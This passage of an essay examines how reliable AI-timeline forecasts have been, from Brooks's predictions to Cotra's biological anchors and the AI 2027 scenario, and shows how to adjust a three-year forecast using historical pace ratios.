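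Brooks (2026) relaxes this standard in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* for one prediction, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo was in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he is very likely right by either standard. But he also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the relaxed standard, Waymo has arguably already shown that prediction to be too pessimistic, yet Brooks still lists it as open.

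Brooks's grade for his AI prediction is also debatable. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling this, although they are a form of deep learning. The scorecard is good evidence that companies promised self-driving cars too early, but much weaker evidence of whether Brooks, or sceptics in general, can predict how fast AI software will improve.

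### Why the bias might be lasting

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Planners imagine the steps that lead to success but leave out the many possible delays because each one seems unlikely.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes experiments in which people predicted when they would finish a task. People who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before on average, so planning in detail made the forecasts worse. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the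 deadline but finished one day before it, which they said was when they usually finished.

The students would have made a nearly perfect forecast if they had taken the outside view by ignoring their plans and giving their usual date.

The planning fallacy applies most directly to the heads of AI companies, since they are forecasting their own projects. They also need to raise money, which gives them another reason to name early dates. The fallacy applies less clearly to outside forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala point out that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take when they aren't directly involved in it. But outsiders who write month-by-month scenarios may make the same mistake as the shoppers with detailed plans.

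The programmer Steve Newman (2023) offers an explanation that could apply just as much to outsiders. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, he argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Engineers have to keep a car in its lane before they can learn how it handles windblown rubbish, and they have to deal with rubbish before the car can travel far enough to encounter many fire engines. Few people foresaw that pranksters would disable self-driving cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete.

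A simple model shows how this affects forecasts. Suppose engineers can see five obstacles, each of which takes a year to overcome, and that solving each one reveals half a new obstacle on average. They forecast five years. But solving those five reveals 2.5 more, solving those reveals 1.25 more, and so on, so the work takes ten years. After five years the engineers can see 2.5 obstacles and forecast another 2.5 years, when five remain. Their pace ratio is 0.5 for every forecast, even though they solve each obstacle on schedule. Anyone who knew the ratio could correct their forecasts by doubling them.

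Progress can also remove obstacles that people expected to face separately. If each solution eliminates a quarter of another obstacle, the same five obstacles take only four years (5/1.25), a pace ratio of 1.25. Something like this happened with language models. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave separate dates, years apart, for several tasks that ChatGPT could do within months of the survey.

Newman also argued that solving a famous problem can show that the problem required less general intelligence than people thought. Early researchers assumed that a computer would have to master thinking to play chess well, and then programmers found that searching through possible moves was enough. A sceptic could say the same about AI's proofs of famous theorems in 2026. This is a good reason not to infer from the proofs alone that human-level AI is close. But Newman doubted that simply making language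 models larger would take them much beyond tasks that people finish in a few minutes. Companies have since combined larger models with other kinds of training to build agents that work for days.

### Choosing the reference class

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for essays, because there are many past essays and the new one resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. With AI, forecasters first have to choose which past cases to compare it with, and each choice leads to a different answer.

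One writer on LessWrong compared the idea of an intelligence explosion to religious and political beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which made growth much faster, and extrapolated from these to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would rather compare it to the origin of life. He calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", and prefers to reason about causes and accept vague conclusions.

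Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about this on a mailing list in 2005. When Yudkowsky wrote that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, suggested using the class of predictions about events that people said were unlike anything before. This is a clever answer, because someone could measure how often such predictions succeed. But Yudkowsky, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, objected to classes that people have to assemble from memory. People will mostly remember the cases that fit their expectations, so someone who expects novel predictions to fail will mostly remember failures.

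Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that people use "outside view" for almost anything, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey and distrusting ideas that sound weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. In one of his examples, someone feels that things usually take longer than expected and therefore doubles a forecast. That person may be right, but the size of the correction comes from intuition, so the experiments on planning don't support that size.

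A critical reviewer of the post replied that the distinction is still useful and that people should just say which meaning they intend. Kokotajlo called this more moderate advice "very sensible", though he preferred his own. As one of the strongest optimists, he has something to gain if people stop citing history to argue against early dates. But his advice is fair to both sides, since it only requires anyone who cites history to name the past cases and show the data.

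The table does this for several classes. It divides a three-year forecast by a pace ratio from each class.

| Class | Example | Pace ratio | What three years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pioneers | Simon on chess, 1957 | 0.25 | 12 years |
| Computer scientists in 1972 | Median for human-level AI | At most 0.78 | At least 3.9 years |
| Heads of AI companies | Todd's rule for predictions six months ahead | 0.33 to 1 | 3 to 9 years |
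| Authors of detailed fast scenarios | *AI 2027* | 0.65 to 0.75 | 4 to 4.6 years |
| Deep-learning forecasters since 2020 | The 2021 group forecast for the MATH benchmark | About 4 | 9 months |

The last ratio is about 4 because the group expected a score of 52% after nearly four years, and AI reached 50% in under a year. Applying that ratio to human-level AI would be just as misleading as applying Simon's. Other forecasts from the same class give very different ratios, such as 0.56 to 0.78 for the AI Digest respondents on SWE-bench Verified.

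Technology forecasts in general don't miss by a single ratio either. Electric cars have sold more slowly in the United States than even Brooks allowed for. But SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him, as its total launches grew from 46 to 582 in eight years. In 1963, Shannon thought that predictions about technology were usually too conservative, because people extend the present in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially.

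The most useful reference class is probably forecasters who worked most like today's. Armstrong and Sotala explain that experts judge well when they get quick feedback and badly when they get none. The pioneers had no feedback on human-level AI and very little on the steps towards it. Forecasters now find out within a year whether they were right about benchmarks, revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. For forecasts of these quantities, their recent record is much better evidence than Simon's.

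The final step to human-level AI is different, since nobody has ever had feedback on it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs new insights. People can predict grind fairly well but are much worse at predicting insights. If human-level AI still needs an insight that nobody has had, the pioneers' record becomes more relevant. But insights can also come sooner than expected. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably wasn't close because the problem was so old, but which AI helped to prove 14 years later.

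### The sceptics' record

A forecast that AI will not do something can look correct for years and then suddenly prove wrong, so a sceptic's record looks best just before a breakthrough. A forecast that AI will do something soon fails when its deadline passes without the breakthrough.

Gary Marcus has been right about products, though he underestimated how far the underlying methods could go. His forecast for agents in 2025 held up well outside programming, but he dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast of the progress in mathematics that followed in 2026.

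One of the most detailed sceptical forecasts is *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), a LessWrong post from March 2025. Ruthenis expected language models to become very useful tools but not to lead to AGI.

| Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Too fast: 41% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| More pre-training will bring only subtle improvements | Reasonable for 2025, doubtful since pre-training sped up in 2026 |
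| Longer reasoning will probably not lead to AI solving mathematics | Doubtful after the proofs of 2026 |
| Reports of AI innovating by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Current methods will not produce AGI | Unexpired |

Ruthenis was too optimistic about FrontierMath. He expected AI to do well on the benchmark sooner than it did, but he didn't expect this to lead to important discoveries.

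He also wrote that if AI solved mathematics, it "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Mathematics isn't finished, but AI has gone far enough beyond what he expected that his other predictions deserve less confidence. He should get credit for stating this condition in advance. A reader objected that the other observations he said would change his mind were so close to AGI that they would give almost no warning.

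Even this sceptical forecast is fairly early. Ruthenis guessed that the missing ideas would take 5 to 15 years, which puts AGI between 2030 and 2040, at least ten years before the LEAP experts' median.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model was the most influential cautious forecast of its time. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain. The "anchors" were quantities from biology, such as the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and the far larger amount involved in the evolution of brains. Cotra then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, given cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms. The median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

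Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra's report with being right about scaling and predicting the AI boom. The report's main error seems to have been its estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Only one study had measured this when Cotra built the model, and its figure was much too low.

An error of this kind affects every later year. Suppose training the AI takes a million times as much effective computation as the largest run so far, and that spending and cheaper chips together triple the available computation every year. If better algorithms add a factor of 1.3 a year, the total grows 3.9-fold a year and the wait is about ten years. If they add a factor of 3, the total grows ninefold a year and the wait is a little over six years. A forecast that assumes 1.3 when the true factor is 3 therefore predicts a wait 1.6 times too long, even if everything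 else in the model is right.

Some critics suspect that social pressure also influenced Cotra's forecast. Forecasters can adjust a model with many uncertain inputs until the answer sounds respectable, and 2050 sounded much more respectable in 2020 than 2030 would have. The critics point out that when Cotra moved her forecast to an earlier date, she changed about five things, mostly after more thought and discussion rather than because of new events. Their suspicion is hard to prove or disprove. Social pressure isn't needed to explain her low figure for algorithms, because she had no other study to choose from.

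The date of the model's main forecast has not passed yet. But Cotra also underestimated AI's progress on software tasks in 2026, even after moving her dates earlier, so cautious forecasters can repeat an error too. Anyone who uses past errors to move the optimists' dates later should also use them to move the sceptics' dates earlier.

### Correcting a three-year forecast

Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster gives a median of three years until a superhuman AI researcher arrives. The simplest correction is to divide the three years by a pace ratio. A ratio of 0.65 gives 4.6 years, which moves the date from December 2029 to mid-2031. A ratio of 0.75 gives four years, or December 2030, and a ratio of 1.0 leaves the forecast unchanged.

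The two lower ratios come from the gradings of *AI 2027*, so they compare progress with the scenario. Kokotajlo's own median implied about 69% of the scenario's speed. Progress was between 0.94 (0.65/0.69) and 1.09 (0.75/0.69) times as fast as his median implied, so his record gives almost no reason to move his date earlier or later.

Forecasters may also have corrected their dates already. If someone's plans suggested two years, but they forecast three because earlier plans had run late, dividing three by 0.65 would count the same evidence twice. The table shows the corrected wait for a published forecast of three years. "Half" means the forecaster has already made half of the adjustment on a logarithmic scale.

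| Pace ratio | No correction yet | Half corrected | Fully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 4.6 years | 3.7 years | 3 years |
| 0.75 | 4.0 years | 3.5 years | 3 years |
| 1.0 | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

We can sometimes tell which column applies. Kokotajlo took his grade of 75% into account when he revised his forecast in August 2026, so he belongs towards the right. A company head who repeats last year's promise with a new date probably belongs on the left. A forecaster who re-estimates a trend from the latest data has corrected for past errors in that trend, but perhaps not for obstacles that haven't appeared yet.

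The correction also assumes the ratio will stay the same. If progress runs at 0.65 of the forecast speed for one year and then at the full forecast speed, because AI speeds up research as the forecaster expected, the wait is about 3.4 years. If it runs at 0.75 for one year and then at 0.5, because companies can no longer increase their spending as quickly, the wait is 5.5 years.

A stable ratio of actual to predicted pace is a stronger assumption than it seems, because many fast forecasts expect progress to accelerate. Suppose a forecast has AI advancing by one unit in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, for a total of seven. If actual progress follows the same path at 0.75 of the speed, it also accelerates and reaches seven units after four years. If it stays at 0.75 units a year, it takes more than nine years. The ratio measured in the first year would be 0.75 in both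 cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

No ratio would correct some forecasters' predictions. Every time Musk forecast self-driving cars, he said they were about one year away. Dividing by 0.5 would have given two years in 2014 and two years again in 2023, so the corrected forecast would have kept failing as the original did.

Even a justified correction leaves a substantial chance of arrival by the original date. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty is lognormal, with about two thirds of the probability between 1.5 and six years. Before any correction, there is a 50% chance of arrival within three years. A pace ratio of 0.75 lowers this to 34%, and 0.65 lowers it to 27%. Simon's ratio of 0.25 would lower it to 2%. Someone planning for the next three years could reasonably treat 27% and 50% much the same, but not 2%, so whether the correction is based on the pioneers' record or on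 recent forecasters' matters far more than whether the ratio is 0.65 or 0.75.
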